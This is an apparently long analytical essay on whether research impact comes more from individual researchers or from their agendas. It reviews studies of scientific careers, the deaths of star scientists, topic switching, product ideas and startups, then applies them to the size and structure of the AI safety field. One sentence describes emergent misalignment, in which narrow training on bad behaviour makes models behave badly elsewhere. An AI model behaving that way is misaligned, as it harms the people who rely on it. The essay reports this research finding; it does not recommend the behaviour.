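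Liu and colleagues explain it with hot streaks. In their model, a scientist's performance jumps to a higher level at a random moment, stays there for a few years and then returns to normal. Because the streak starts at random, the best paper still falls at a random place in the career, consistent with the random-impact rule. When they fitted this model to individual careers, 90% of scientists had at least one streak, and 68% of those had only one. Streaks most commonly lasted 3.7 years. Scientists didn't publish more during a streak, but their papers were cited more.

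The 90% figure is less certain than the finding that the best papers cluster. To find streaks, the team first smoothed each career with a moving average, which can make chance variation look like a streak. They tried to guard against this by ignoring short or weak streaks and checking the fit against simulated noise.

In the simulations that reproduced the clustering, Liu and colleagues raised a scientist's log citations by 1.0 during a streak, which multiplies citations by 2.7. This increase in log citations is more than one standard deviation of Q in the same data. They chose the value for the simulation and did not estimate it as an average, so it is only a guide, but it suggests that an ordinary scientist during a streak can look better than a strong scientist outside one.

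Constant Q still works as an approximation over a whole career, because performance after a streak returned to about its earlier level, and scientists with a higher normal level also reached higher levels during their streaks. Sinatra and colleagues compared the two halves of a career, so they could easily have missed a four-year streak. The approximation is much worse for someone with only a few years of papers, all of which may have come during a streak. An employer who hires her on that record will probably be disappointed, and will overlook others whose streaks haven't started.

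A streak might also reflect an agenda effect, since the person stays the same while her impact rises and then falls. Liu and colleagues considered a version of this explanation in which a scientist stumbles on a groundbreaking idea, writes several papers from it, and gradually loses the advantage as others catch up. They also considered a fruitful collaboration that builds up and dissolves slowly. Neither pattern fitted the careers as well as a sudden start and end, and they concluded that several causes probably combine. Their test rules out the simple version of the agenda explanation in which the advantage fades slowly. A streak could still end suddenly because the agenda stops producing results or the researcher drops it for something new.

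### What else Q contains

By construction, Q includes anything that raises or lowers the impact of all of a scientist's papers by the same factor, though people often read it as talent. Sinatra and colleagues call it a "sustained ability", but they say that nobody knows how far it depends on a scientist's education, institution or subfield.

A scientist's Q depends partly on their field's citation habits. If papers in one part of physics get twice as many citations as papers in another, everyone who stays in the first part has double the Q. This may be one reason Q varied more among the scientists Liu and colleagues studied, who came from many disciplines, than among the physicists.

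Sinatra and colleagues checked for the influence of collaborators by recalculating Q with each one left out, and Q hardly changed. They also divided the credit for each paper unequally among its authors, and the model still worked. These checks make it unlikely that many scientists owe their Q to one brilliant co-author, but they don't rule out the effect of a good laboratory, which supplies equipment, students and advice through dozens of people at once.

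Fame that scientists earn during their careers can't explain much of Q. Papers published after a scientist's greatest success did no better than earlier ones, though they should have if fame brought citations. Q also did not generally rise with age. But a famous supervisor or university could still help a scientist from the first paper to the last, and that advantage would look the same as talent.

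Some evidence for talent predates all of these influences. Daniel and Todd describe a study by Agarwal and Gaulé of contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 4.5% more citations in later mathematical work, so ten extra points were associated with roughly 55% more. The link was almost as strong among contestants who took their doctorates at the same university. A teenager's score can't reflect her future laboratory or research topic, though it may affect which ones she can choose. Q therefore very likely includes some personal ability, at least in mathematics.

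Long-held agendas are the hardest influence to separate from talent. A physicist who spends forty years on superconductors could owe a high and stable Q to her ability or to her subject. The stability of Q is equally good evidence that Q belongs to the person and that people keep their subjects. If subjects and laboratories accounted for half the variance of log Q in the 2016 study, independently of talent, one standard deviation of talent would multiply a paper's citations by 1.4 instead of 1.6.

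Agenda quality can also affect p. If a scientist moves from a poor agenda to a good one, their values of p will be low at first and then high, and the model will treat the change as luck. Janosov and colleagues acknowledge that p may contain more than randomness. The 82% of variance that lies within careers is therefore a mixture of true chance and differences between projects that someone might have foreseen.

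A scientist's Q includes her research taste. Sinatra and colleagues describe scientists as picking projects at random and then improving them by a factor of Q, and they cite the lack of correlation between Q and p, a project's initial potential, as evidence. But if a scientist always chose better projects, her average would be higher, and the method would include that average in her Q, leaving the correlation at zero. Citation counts alone can't show whether a high Q comes from choosing good problems or from solving ordinary ones well.

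For these physicists, the fitted spread of Q is best read as an upper bound on the researcher effect, as long as strong researchers don't systematically end up on weak subjects. The spread may well be wider among everyone who starts a research career, because the sample leaves out those who gave up early. A tighter estimate requires cases in which a scientist changes topic, or dies and leaves the topic to others.

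## What happens when people and ideas are separated

Scientists are separated from their subjects when they die, change topic or hand an idea to a stranger. The main studies of such events cover medicine, physics, household gadgets and start-ups, not AI safety, but they come closer to an experiment on the two claims than career records can.

### When a star scientist dies

Eminent scientists can choose whom to work with, so the fact that their collaborators tend to do well is weak evidence that working with them helps. A sudden death ends a collaboration for reasons unrelated to anyone's work. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger and while still doing research. The 112 came from a pool of 10,349 scientists who were highly cited, highly funded or prize-winning. That pool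 was about 5% of the profession, so some of them were less eminent than "superstar" suggests.

The stars had 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. The team matched nearly every one with a similar scientist whose star collaborator was still alive. They counted each person's papers per year, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals. After a star died, the co-authors' output fell by about 8% compared with that of the matched scientists. Part of the loss was papers they would have written with the star, but the drop was still about 5% when the team left out all joint papers. The decline took three or four years to show clearly, and there was no sign of recovery.

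Each star had 47 of these co-authors on average, so even a 5% loss each adds up to roughly what two and a half of them would have produced. That is a lot, given how loose most of the ties were. At least half of the co-authors had written only one paper with the star, and on average more than nine years had passed since the last joint paper. As a check, the team assigned false death dates to the matched scientists' own stars and found no effect.

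Overlap in subject affected co-authors' losses more than the star's connections did. The estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, compared with about 6% for the rest, though the difference is barely statistically significant. Co-authors of the most cited stars also seem to have lost more than others, while co-authors of the best-funded stars did not. Co-authors of stars with ties to the grant panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, did not lose the most, as they should have if stars mattered because they helped co-authors get funding and other opportunities. The stars' former trainees and colleagues at the same institution did not lose the most either. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas that they could not replace.

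If the study is right, part of a star's impact appears in other people's publication records. Dividing impact into researcher and agenda effects would credit that part to the co-authors, or to the agenda they shared with the star, and would understate what the field loses when the star goes. This supports the researcher claim. But the study only followed people who had worked with the star, so it doesn't show whether other people's output grew as theirs fell.

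### Outsiders in the dead star's subfield

Two members of the same team, with a coauthor, later looked for that somebody else in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019). The title comes from a remark by the physicist Max Planck, who thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The study covered 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, some suddenly and others after an illness.

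The researchers defined subfields by the content of papers, so that the definition did not depend on who knew whom. For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of medical research, to find the papers with the most similar titles, abstracts and keywords. Each cluster of related papers counted as one subfield. They compared the 3,076 resulting subfields, which had an average of 76 papers each by the time the star died, with 31,142 subfields around stars who were still alive. They left the star's own papers out of the count.

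After the death, the star's former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 9% more. Most of this growth came from people who had written little or nothing in the subfield before, and few of them were the star's old competitors.

The number of papers by non-collaborators increased most among the most highly cited work. The number below the 75th percentile for citations in medical research did not increase significantly. The number between the 75th and 95th percentiles rose by 13%, the number between the 95th and 99th by 26%, and the number in the top 1% by 38%.

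The team infers that outsiders had stayed away while the star was alive because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Growth after the death was about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and close to zero in those of the less cited. Deliberate obstruction by the stars is unlikely, since only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before they died, and only three edited a journal. In some cases the star's friends may have kept outsiders out afterwards. Where unusually many of a highly cited star's co-authors sat on grant panels, outsiders did not publish more after the death. These comparisons between subfields are only correlations, since the subfields differed in other ways too.

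### Why co-authors lose and the subfield grows

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a star's death is bad for science because they counted different things. *Superstar Extinction* counted everything that particular people published, on any subject, while the later study counted everything published on particular subjects by anyone except the star.

Suppose that people other than the star write 100 papers in a subfield over some period. The star's co-authors write 11 of them, which was the average share, and everyone else writes 89. After the star dies, the co-authors' output falls to about 9 papers and everyone else's rises to about 97. The total rises to roughly 105, even though the co-authors publish less. The measured increase was about 5%, but it is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero.

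Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers' total output stayed the same, so their extra papers in the dead star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. Science as a whole therefore lost the star's own work and some of the co-authors' work, while some of the remaining research shifted into the star's subfield. Whether that shift was an improvement depends on what the newcomers would otherwise have worked on, and the team declines to draw policy conclusions.

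An agenda includes an approach as well as a problem. Work on the problem continued without the star, but her approach seems to have declined along with the output of the people who had shared it. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central problems using other approaches. Growth came only from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield, and the number of papers that did not cite the star grew about twice as fast as the number that did. The newcomers mostly built on other work and, measured by later citations, did not overturn the star's findings.

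The growth was also largest where the star's work had been losing momentum in the years before death. This suggests that agendas can be exhausted, and that an eminent person may keep one going after a newcomer with a different approach could have done better. A star can slow progress on a problem even while being very valuable to collaborators. Azoulay and colleagues point out that the final years don't represent a whole career, since the stars presumably earned their position by advancing their subfields.

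### Departments that lost their colleagues

In 1933 Germany's new Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, including university scientists. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used the dismissals to test whether good colleagues make a scientist more productive. He collected data on all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and followed the ones who stayed.

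According to Onozuka's Japanese review of the study (2012), between 13% and 18% of university researchers lost their posts in 1933 and 1934. Many had above-average records, and several had won Nobel Prizes. Some departments lost more than half of their members, while others at the same university lost nobody. This made it possible to compare scientists whose departments collapsed with scientists whose departments did not.

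Losing colleagues, even very distinguished ones, had no detectable effect on the productivity of the scientists who stayed. This agrees with *Superstar Extinction*, where co-authors at the star's institution lost no more productivity than co-authors elsewhere. An earlier version of *Peer Effects in Science* found that professors did depend on the quality of their co-authors, and doctoral students on the quality of their department. The people who matter to an established scientist seem to be those working on related problems, wherever they are.

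The departments fared much worse. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the dismissals with the bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output persistently, by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it only temporarily, by 0.05. Dismissing star scientists did far more damage than dismissing others.

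The two results suggest that a strong department was strong because of the particular people in it. When they left, the department lost their output, but the remaining members became neither more nor less productive. This is good evidence against the idea that a distinguished institution makes its members distinguished, and to that extent it supports the researcher claim. It does not count against the agenda claim, because a physics department contains many agendas and the dismissed scientists could take theirs abroad.

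Many émigré chemists took their subjects with them. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, compared American patents in these chemists' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés caused this increase by drawing new researchers into their fields, not by making the inventors already there more productive.

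In this case newcomers entered the subject after eminent scientists arrived, whereas in American medicine they entered after eminent scientists died. The most likely explanation is that the subjects were at different stages. An expert who brings a little-known subject to a new country shows others that it is worth entering, while one who has dominated a subject for decades may make outsiders think there is nothing left for them to do. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the same person could attract people to an agenda at first and deter them later.

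### Scientists who change topic

Voluntary moves between subjects show how the same people do on different ones, which we cannot learn from deaths and dismissals that remove people from a subject. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of how far each new piece of work is from the researcher's earlier work. According to a summary from Nature Asia, they applied it to 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents from 1985 to 2015.

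Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact the new work had, which they call the pivot penalty. Papers written after a large move were harder to publish, gathered fewer citations and were less likely to be among the most cited 5%. Patents followed a similar pattern. They found the penalty across fields and career stages, among more and less productive researchers, and in different funding and collaboration settings.

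If impact depended only on the quality of the researcher and the subject, the subject's distance from the researcher's earlier work would not matter. The penalty therefore suggests that the match between researcher and subject matters too. Match explained little among inventors who changed firms, but those inventors could keep their subject when they moved.

There are other possible explanations. Some people change topic because their work is going badly, and their next papers might have been weak on any subject. Others may need a few years to learn the new material, but that effect would be temporary, whereas a true match effect would remain after years on the new subject. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier version for The Unjournal, suggests that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer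 might also play a part. It also questions measuring distance by journals rather than fields, and says the benefits of changing topic deserved more attention.

The COVID-19 pandemic helps resolve some of these doubts. It gave successful scientists an urgent reason to change topic, so they were less likely to be switching because their previous work had failed. Papers about COVID-19 generally had a high impact because so many people wanted the information, but their impact still fell sharply the further the scientists had moved from their old fields.

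So taking up the subject raised a scientist's impact, and moving far from her earlier work lowered it. A scientist deciding whether to switch would have to compare the two effects. If, for example, the new subject doubled the impact of any paper and the distance reduced hers by 30%, she would still have 1.4 times her usual impact. If the distance reduced it by 60%, she would have only 0.8 times her usual impact and would do better to stay.

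The success of outsiders who entered subfields after a star scientist died doesn't necessarily contradict the pivot penalty. Those outsiders chose when to enter and what to work on, and probably entered because something they already knew was useful there. Their success was also measured differently, by the rise in the number of highly cited papers in the subfield relative to other subfields, which doesn't tell us whether the newcomers did better there than in their previous fields.

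Q is a constant that describes how much impact a scientist's papers consistently have. Most scientists stay close to their subject, so if the penalty partly comes from losing a good match between scientist and subject, a high Q may partly reflect a match that the scientist would lose by moving. This is another reason to treat the spread of Q as an upper bound on the researcher effect.

### Research ideas in the hands of strangers

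In all of these cases, people chose their own subjects at some point. For a cleaner test, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned each of 43 expert researchers an idea to carry out, from either another expert or a large language model. Reviewers then scored the finished work, and the team compared these scores with those the same ideas had received as proposals.

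An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that reviewers preferred the model's proposals to the experts'. That advantage disappeared once people had carried out the proposed research. The table gives the changes in average scores reported in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

| What reviewers scored | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
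| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Reviewers who see only a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, and they can be generous. When reviewers could see the experiments in finished papers, the average effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for the model's ideas, but only from 4.83 to 4.78 for the experts' ideas.

Ideas were assigned at random, so better researchers were equally likely to receive either kind. The larger fall for AI ideas must therefore come from the ideas or from how reviewers had judged them beforehand. Si and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that people caused it by changing the ideas while carrying them out.

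Who carries out an idea may still matter. Random assignment cancels out differences between the executors so that the ideas can be compared fairly. If the best of the 43 executors could add two points to any idea and the worst could add none, the average gap between AI and human ideas would be the same as if all 43 were equally good. To measure how much the executor matters, a study would have to give the same idea to several people and several ideas to each person. This would produce the kind of data that economists try to get from workers who change employers, without the problem that workers choose where to go. Even that study would not show the difference between an expert and a beginner if it used the same 43 people, because all of them were experts.

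The experiment is also weaker evidence for the agenda claim than it appears. If ideas differed enormously in value, the finished projects should differ too. But after execution the two groups were only 0.65 points apart on effectiveness, and the difference was not statistically significant when the team counted each idea once. The main change was in the reviewers' opinion of the AI ideas, which had been too high. The experiment therefore shows that judgements of untested ideas can be unreliable, but tells us little about how much a good idea is worth. An idea for a single project is much smaller than an agenda, which can produce dozens of projects and change direction when one of them fails.

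### Products and companies

Business researchers have asked the same question about inventions. *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* (2015), an early abstract of a study by Kornish and Ulrich, contrasts two proverbial answers. The first is that a bad idea will fail whoever develops it, because nobody can make a silk purse out of a sow's ear. The second is that an innovator with enough resources can, like King Midas, make something valuable out of nearly anything. These answers correspond closely to the agenda claim and the researcher claim, respectively.

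In *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich tested how much the original idea matters to a product's success. They used the original idea descriptions, final designs and sales figures from Quirky, a company that developed household products from ideas submitted by the public. According to the American Marketing Association's *Does the Original Product Idea Always Mean Go-To Market Success?*, Quirky held weekly contests with more than 100 entries each and developed the best ones, and the study covered 160 of the resulting products. The association's other digest, *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter* (2017), summarises the answer as "very important".

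Quirky is a useful test because the same company developed all the ideas in a similar way, with help from the same community. Differences in sales are therefore more likely to come from the ideas than if 160 inventors had each developed their own. The study left out the ideas that Quirky rejected. The contest winners probably varied less than all the entries did, so the link between idea and sales may be stronger among ideas in general.

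The same features prevent a comparison between ideas and people. If every idea passes through the same company, the company cannot be the reason one product sells better than another, however good its designers are. Quirky's products also sold for less than $150, and a good idea for a kitchen gadget may contain most of what someone needs to make it, which usually isn't true of a good idea for a research project.

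Investors sometimes talk about betting on the jockey (a company's managers) or the horse (its business). *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* (Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, 2009) followed 50 venture-backed companies from their early business plans until after they went public. The companies nearly always stayed in the same line of business, but many of their managers left. The pattern was similar among all American companies that went public in 2004, so it was not limited to venture-backed companies.

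The team concluded that investors should give more weight to the business. Chicago Booth's *Bet on the Horse*, a summary of the study, adds that investors regularly replaced managers who did not suit the company. The team found no case in which investors had backed good managers and then substantially changed the business. Kaplan said that companies at the very beginning might be an exception, before they have patents, shops or established processes to hold them together.

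Of the business studies, this one is closest to the agenda claim because it describes ideas that kept working after other people took over. But it has two serious weaknesses. First, it includes only companies that succeeded, so it omits those that kept their business and went bankrupt, and those whose good managers failed to rescue a bad business. Second, a change of managers does not show that managers are unimportant, since investors may replace a founder because they think the right manager will make a great difference. The study shows only that a successful business can usually find another competent manager.

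Chicago Booth Review's *Should the 'Jockey' Come Before the 'Horse'?* (2025) describes a more recent study by Jang and Kaplan of one American venture capital firm's internal decisions between 2015 and 2021. The results suggest that such firms may put too much weight on the founding team. The study covers only one firm and does not settle how much founders matter, but it is a warning to anyone who finds impressive people easier to judge than promising ideas.

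### Applying the results to a young field

AI safety is young, and its researchers do not agree on how to measure success. The evidence from established fields applies to it unevenly.

The loss of a star could hurt more in a young field. *Superstar Extinction* found a larger effect on younger co-authors, and no detectable effect on those who had finished their degrees more than about 25 years earlier. In a field where many people are early in their careers, co-authors might therefore lose more than 5% or 8% of their output. The finding that losing department colleagues had no effect is harder to apply to such a field. German professors in 1933 belonged to old disciplines with journals and contacts all over the country. In a small field, much of the important discussion may happen in a few offices and go unpublished, so a department colleague could be much harder to replace.

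Outsiders can move into a field after a star's death only if they know the problem and are able to work on it. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over more often in fields that need expensive equipment, and succession to be easier where people work alone or in small groups. AI safety includes both kinds of work. A theorist can take up a dead colleague's problem without special equipment, but an outsider cannot easily take over work on a company's unreleased models. Azoulay and colleagues also note that control by a few leaders may be useful when a field is starting, because it lets people build on shared assumptions. A young agenda that loses its originator may stop, since it has had no time to become stale or to attract people who were waiting to enter.

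The pivot penalty is probably relevant to most people in a young field, because they trained in something else. The nearest parallel is the pandemic, when scientists from many fields moved to a new and urgent problem. Pandemic papers were highly cited partly because so many people were writing about the same thing. If AI safety grew quickly, its papers would get more citations for the same reason, whether or not they reduced any risk.

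*The Ideation–Execution Gap* resembles AI safety research most closely in the kind of work involved, but its finished projects were easier to judge. Reviewers could see from the experiments whether a method had worked. A safety researcher can show that a method detects lies in today's models and still not know whether it will detect them in the systems that could cause a catastrophe. Judging the impact of finished safety research therefore involves some of the same guesswork that made reviewers overrate the proposals.

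The business studies depend on a market to expose failure. A gadget that nobody wants does not sell, and a company with a bad business eventually runs out of money. A safety agenda that reduces no risk can keep attracting researchers and grants as long as people believe in it. Its survival under new leaders would therefore be weaker evidence of its value than a business's survival is. Most safety agendas are also still close to the stage at which Kaplan was willing to make an exception and back the people over the business.

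## How safety research output is spread over people and agendas

Estimates of the size of the AI safety field depend on who counts as part of it. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) adds up the staff of organisations that focus on AI safety. It estimates the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Several readers thought these totals were too low. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical staff, where McAleese had counted 10, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing.

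Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 9,634 people who had published on AI safety but not on AI ethics. That is 16 times McAleese's technical count, but 87% of them had written only one paper. This figure somewhat overstates the share of one-time authors in AI safety, because prolific authors are more likely to have also published on ethics and so been excluded. Among all 20,690 authors in either field, 78% had one paper. AI safety therefore seems to have a core of a few thousand people at most, and many more who contribute once.

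The number of papers depends even more on the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, uses a very broad one. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles related to AI safety published between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

### How the work divides between agendas

The most detailed list of agendas is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, from the research group Arb. It covers the year to November 2025 and counts only work meant to prevent future AI systems from doing great unintended harm. It describes 74 agendas and lists papers and posts under each. Together the lists have 772 entries, some of which appear under more than one agenda.

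| Kind of work | Agendas | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, controlling and studying current models from the outside | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Settings with many AI systems or many people | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |

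The seven largest agendas hold 30% of the entries, compared with about 9% if every agenda had the same number. The largest is red-teaming, in which researchers attack current models to see what goes wrong. It has 57 entries, while the median agenda has eight or nine. So output is uneven, but no agenda dominates. The result also depends on how the reviewers divided the work into agendas. They treat two closely related kinds of interpretability as separate agendas, and merging them would create the largest agenda, with 77 entries.

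Published output is a poor guide to how many people work on an agenda. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its own outputs. Most of them are on the teams that prepare companies' models for release. McAleese counted only slightly more people in all of technical safety, yet the agenda has just 18 entries. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, gives an estimate of 2 to 20 people for weak-to-strong generalisation, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

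The reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda, and some errors remained. A reader from AE Studio found that the entries for the company's work had invented titles, apparently written by a language model.

### How many people work on superintelligence

*PSA*, a short 2026 forum post by two AI safety researchers, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues an idea of Paul Christiano's, some teams at Google DeepMind, scattered individuals, and probably a new organisation called Sequent. They thought most of the field does indirect work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or advising on policy. They did not call this a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment.

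McAleese's table supports them if we count only theoretical work. It includes eight people at active groups that study the mathematical foundations of agents, and four at ARC. These twelve make up 2% of the technical total, though that count leaves out theorists at DeepMind and in universities.

One reader replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, which would be at least a third of McAleese's technical count. The reader counted research on supervising models that are hard to check, interpretability, and how honesty learned in training carries over to new situations. Another reader asked why the post counted debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, but not similar methods. Debate only produces a training signal, and that reader did not expect it to keep working at every level of ability.

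The two sides disagree mainly about whether lessons from today's models will apply to superintelligent ones. Sceptics think researchers who focus on current systems will drift towards methods that work only because those systems are weak. They add that nobody can test a method on a superintelligence without first building one, which may be fatal. The reader who counted a few hundred people accepts that incremental methods might fail if AI began to improve very quickly, and thinks the field underrates foundational work. But this reader expects much of the progress to come from better measurements and a better scientific understanding of misalignment.

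If the sceptics are right, the agenda claim holds in an extreme form, because only a few dozen people are working on agendas that could matter and even the most gifted researcher elsewhere would achieve little. If lessons from current models do apply, hundreds of people are working on agendas that could help, and talent could explain much more of the difference in impact.

### Who writes the most

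Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected preprints and posts from the Alignment Forum, where researchers share ideas before or instead of publishing them formally. Most authors had fewer than five articles, but six had more than 60. The team used software to sort the articles into five clusters by their text and listed the most prolific authors in each, so the top five authors' share of a cluster can be calculated.

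| Cluster | Articles | Articles by the top five authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of alignment | 988 | 444 | 45% |
| AI systems that act in an environment | 567 | 163 | 29% |
| Human values and preferences | 670 | 165 | 25% |
| AI governance | 383 | 70 | 18% |
| AI systems used as tools, such as language models | 593 | 75 | 13% |

These shares are upper limits, because an article by two of the five counts twice. They also mix different kinds of work. People who study foundations tend to post short pieces on the forum, often alone, while research on language models more often appears as long papers with many authors. Someone with 150 posts may have done no more research than someone with 15 papers. The table shows that a few people write much of the theoretical literature, but not that they produce most of its value.

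### How concentrated citations are

A small share of American and Chinese AI safety articles appears to receive most of the citations. ETO's *AI safety* reports that American researchers published 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, with an average of 48.1 citations each, or about 569,000 in total. A second table, which apparently covers the most-cited tenth of the world's safety articles from each year, includes 1,643 American articles with an average of 235.3 citations, or about 387,000 in total. So 14% of the American articles received 68% of the citations. The same calculation for China gives 65% for a similar share of articles.

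If citations follow a lognormal distribution, these figures imply that the top 1% of American articles received about 22% of the citations. That is close to the 20% in World A, World B and the sorted world, so it is compatible with either claim. ETO counts citations by article, country and organisation, so the figures do not show what share of citations went to the most-cited authors.

Research on bias in AI, a neighbouring field, gives some idea of how much a paper's topic affects its citations. *Whose Fairness?* (2026) analysed 692 papers and reports a median of 13 citations for papers on fairness in general, 6 for papers on language models and 2.5 for papers on data in the form of networks. A typical author could apparently gain or lose a factor of five in citations by changing topic. Some of that gap may come from stronger researchers choosing the more popular topics, and some from the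 size of the audience.

A single paper can also account for much of an organization's citation total. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They credited OpenAI with about 17,700 citations, but noted that their data seemed to lack an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had 13,000. Including that paper would raise the total to about 30,700, and it would account for 42% of them.

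### Four researchers who worked on several problems

Kirchner and colleagues' clusters allow a crude version of the movers method. Stuart Armstrong was among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters, and Christiano in two. Both evidently stayed productive when they changed subjects. These rankings don't measure influence, so we have to look at particular careers to learn about it.

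Christiano was the first author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which trained AI systems by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. Developers later applied the method to language models, and it became a standard part of building chatbots. In 2018 he and two colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, and in 2021 he and others at ARC set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Both ideas still attract researchers, and the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has six entries for debate and nine for work on extracting latent knowledge. But neither has been adopted nearly as widely as the 2017 method. Christiano started work on all three problems, so his fixed traits, such as talent, can't explain the difference. It must come from the agendas, from how well they suited him, or from timing and luck. Adoption isn't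 the same as impact, though, and one of the later ideas could still reduce more risk.

Owain Evans's results were more even. He co-wrote *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that developers widely used to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) showed that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Two years later he and his colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The 2025 review already has 17 entries for that agenda. Evans worked with largely different co-authors each time, which makes his record better evidence for a researcher effect than Christiano's. But all three projects used fairly simple experiments to find surprising behaviour in language models, so his success may depend on staying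 with a kind of work that suits him.

Chris Olah has pursued much the same agenda at three companies. He co-wrote *Feature Visualization* (2017) at Google, *Zoom In* (2020) at OpenAI and *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) at Anthropic. All three papers try to work out what the parts of a neural network represent. Many others have taken up this work, and the two interpretability agendas closest to it account for 10% of the entries in the 2025 review. Olah's career suggests that his success did not depend on any one company, but it doesn't show how much of that success came from his ability and how much from the promise of interpretability.

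Ethan Perez moved between related problems. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), he and colleagues at DeepMind used one model to find harmful behaviour in another. Later that year, at Anthropic, he led a study that used models to write tests of other models' behaviour and found that larger models more often repeated a user's opinions back to them. In 2024 he was a senior author of a paper that reported that debates between language models helped judges reach correct answers. Red-teaming and automated tests have since become common, but many other people were also entering those areas then.

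### Other explanations for their success

Christiano, Olah and Perez have all spent part of their careers at leading AI companies, which have more computing power than universities and access to unreleased models. Strauss and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for topic, a company's paper has up to about a 9% chance of being among the top 1% by citations, compared with 1–2% or less for a university's paper. These estimates cover all generative AI research, and companies may hire people whose papers would be highly cited anywhere. Christiano's record is fairly consistent with company resources increasing impact, because he did his most widely adopted work at OpenAI and the latent knowledge work at a much smaller organisation. Evans's record is not, because he built his career outside the leading AI companies. McAleese's table lists only three staff at his group, Truthful AI.

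Collaborators could also explain some of the pattern. Christiano and Olah wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with four others, and much of the field adopted the research agenda it set out. Dario Amodei was its first author and also co-wrote Christiano's 2017 and 2018 papers, so he shares any credit for them.

People who move between organisations also tend to be unusually well connected. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped the co-authors of 200 papers that its authors considered central to the field. Fewer than 10% of the 1,815 researchers had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the quarter who did most to link other researchers. Someone with many contacts is more likely to hear about a promising project early and be invited to join it. A study of people who move would therefore overstate how well an ordinary researcher would do after changing agendas.

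A well-known name or employer also attracts attention. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of safety research up to 2020, originally included a paper that Dan Hendrycks wrote with co-authors at DeepMind, but left out another of his papers from the same year that had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. The compilers had found papers partly by asking safety organisations for lists of their work, so they were more likely to miss researchers outside those organisations. Physicists' papers got no more citations after a great success than before it, but reputation may matter more in a field where people learn about new work from a few forums and personal contacts.

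The most serious problem is that these four are famous because they succeeded. Suppose that 604 equally able researchers each try three projects, and every project has a 10% chance of becoming influential. By luck alone, about 17 people would have at least two influential projects (604 × 0.028 ≈ 17). If each person tried ten projects, about 160 would. Any four of them, picked as examples, would appear to have a talent for choosing and solving problems.

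A fair test would choose people after their first success and follow all of their later projects, including the forgotten ones. In the three-project example, about 60 people would succeed on the first attempt, and about six of them would succeed on the second by luck alone. If 20 did, they must have had some lasting advantage. That advantage might be reputation or a good employer rather than talent, so the test would also have to compare them with people who had similar positions but no early success.

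### Why citations can mislead in both directions

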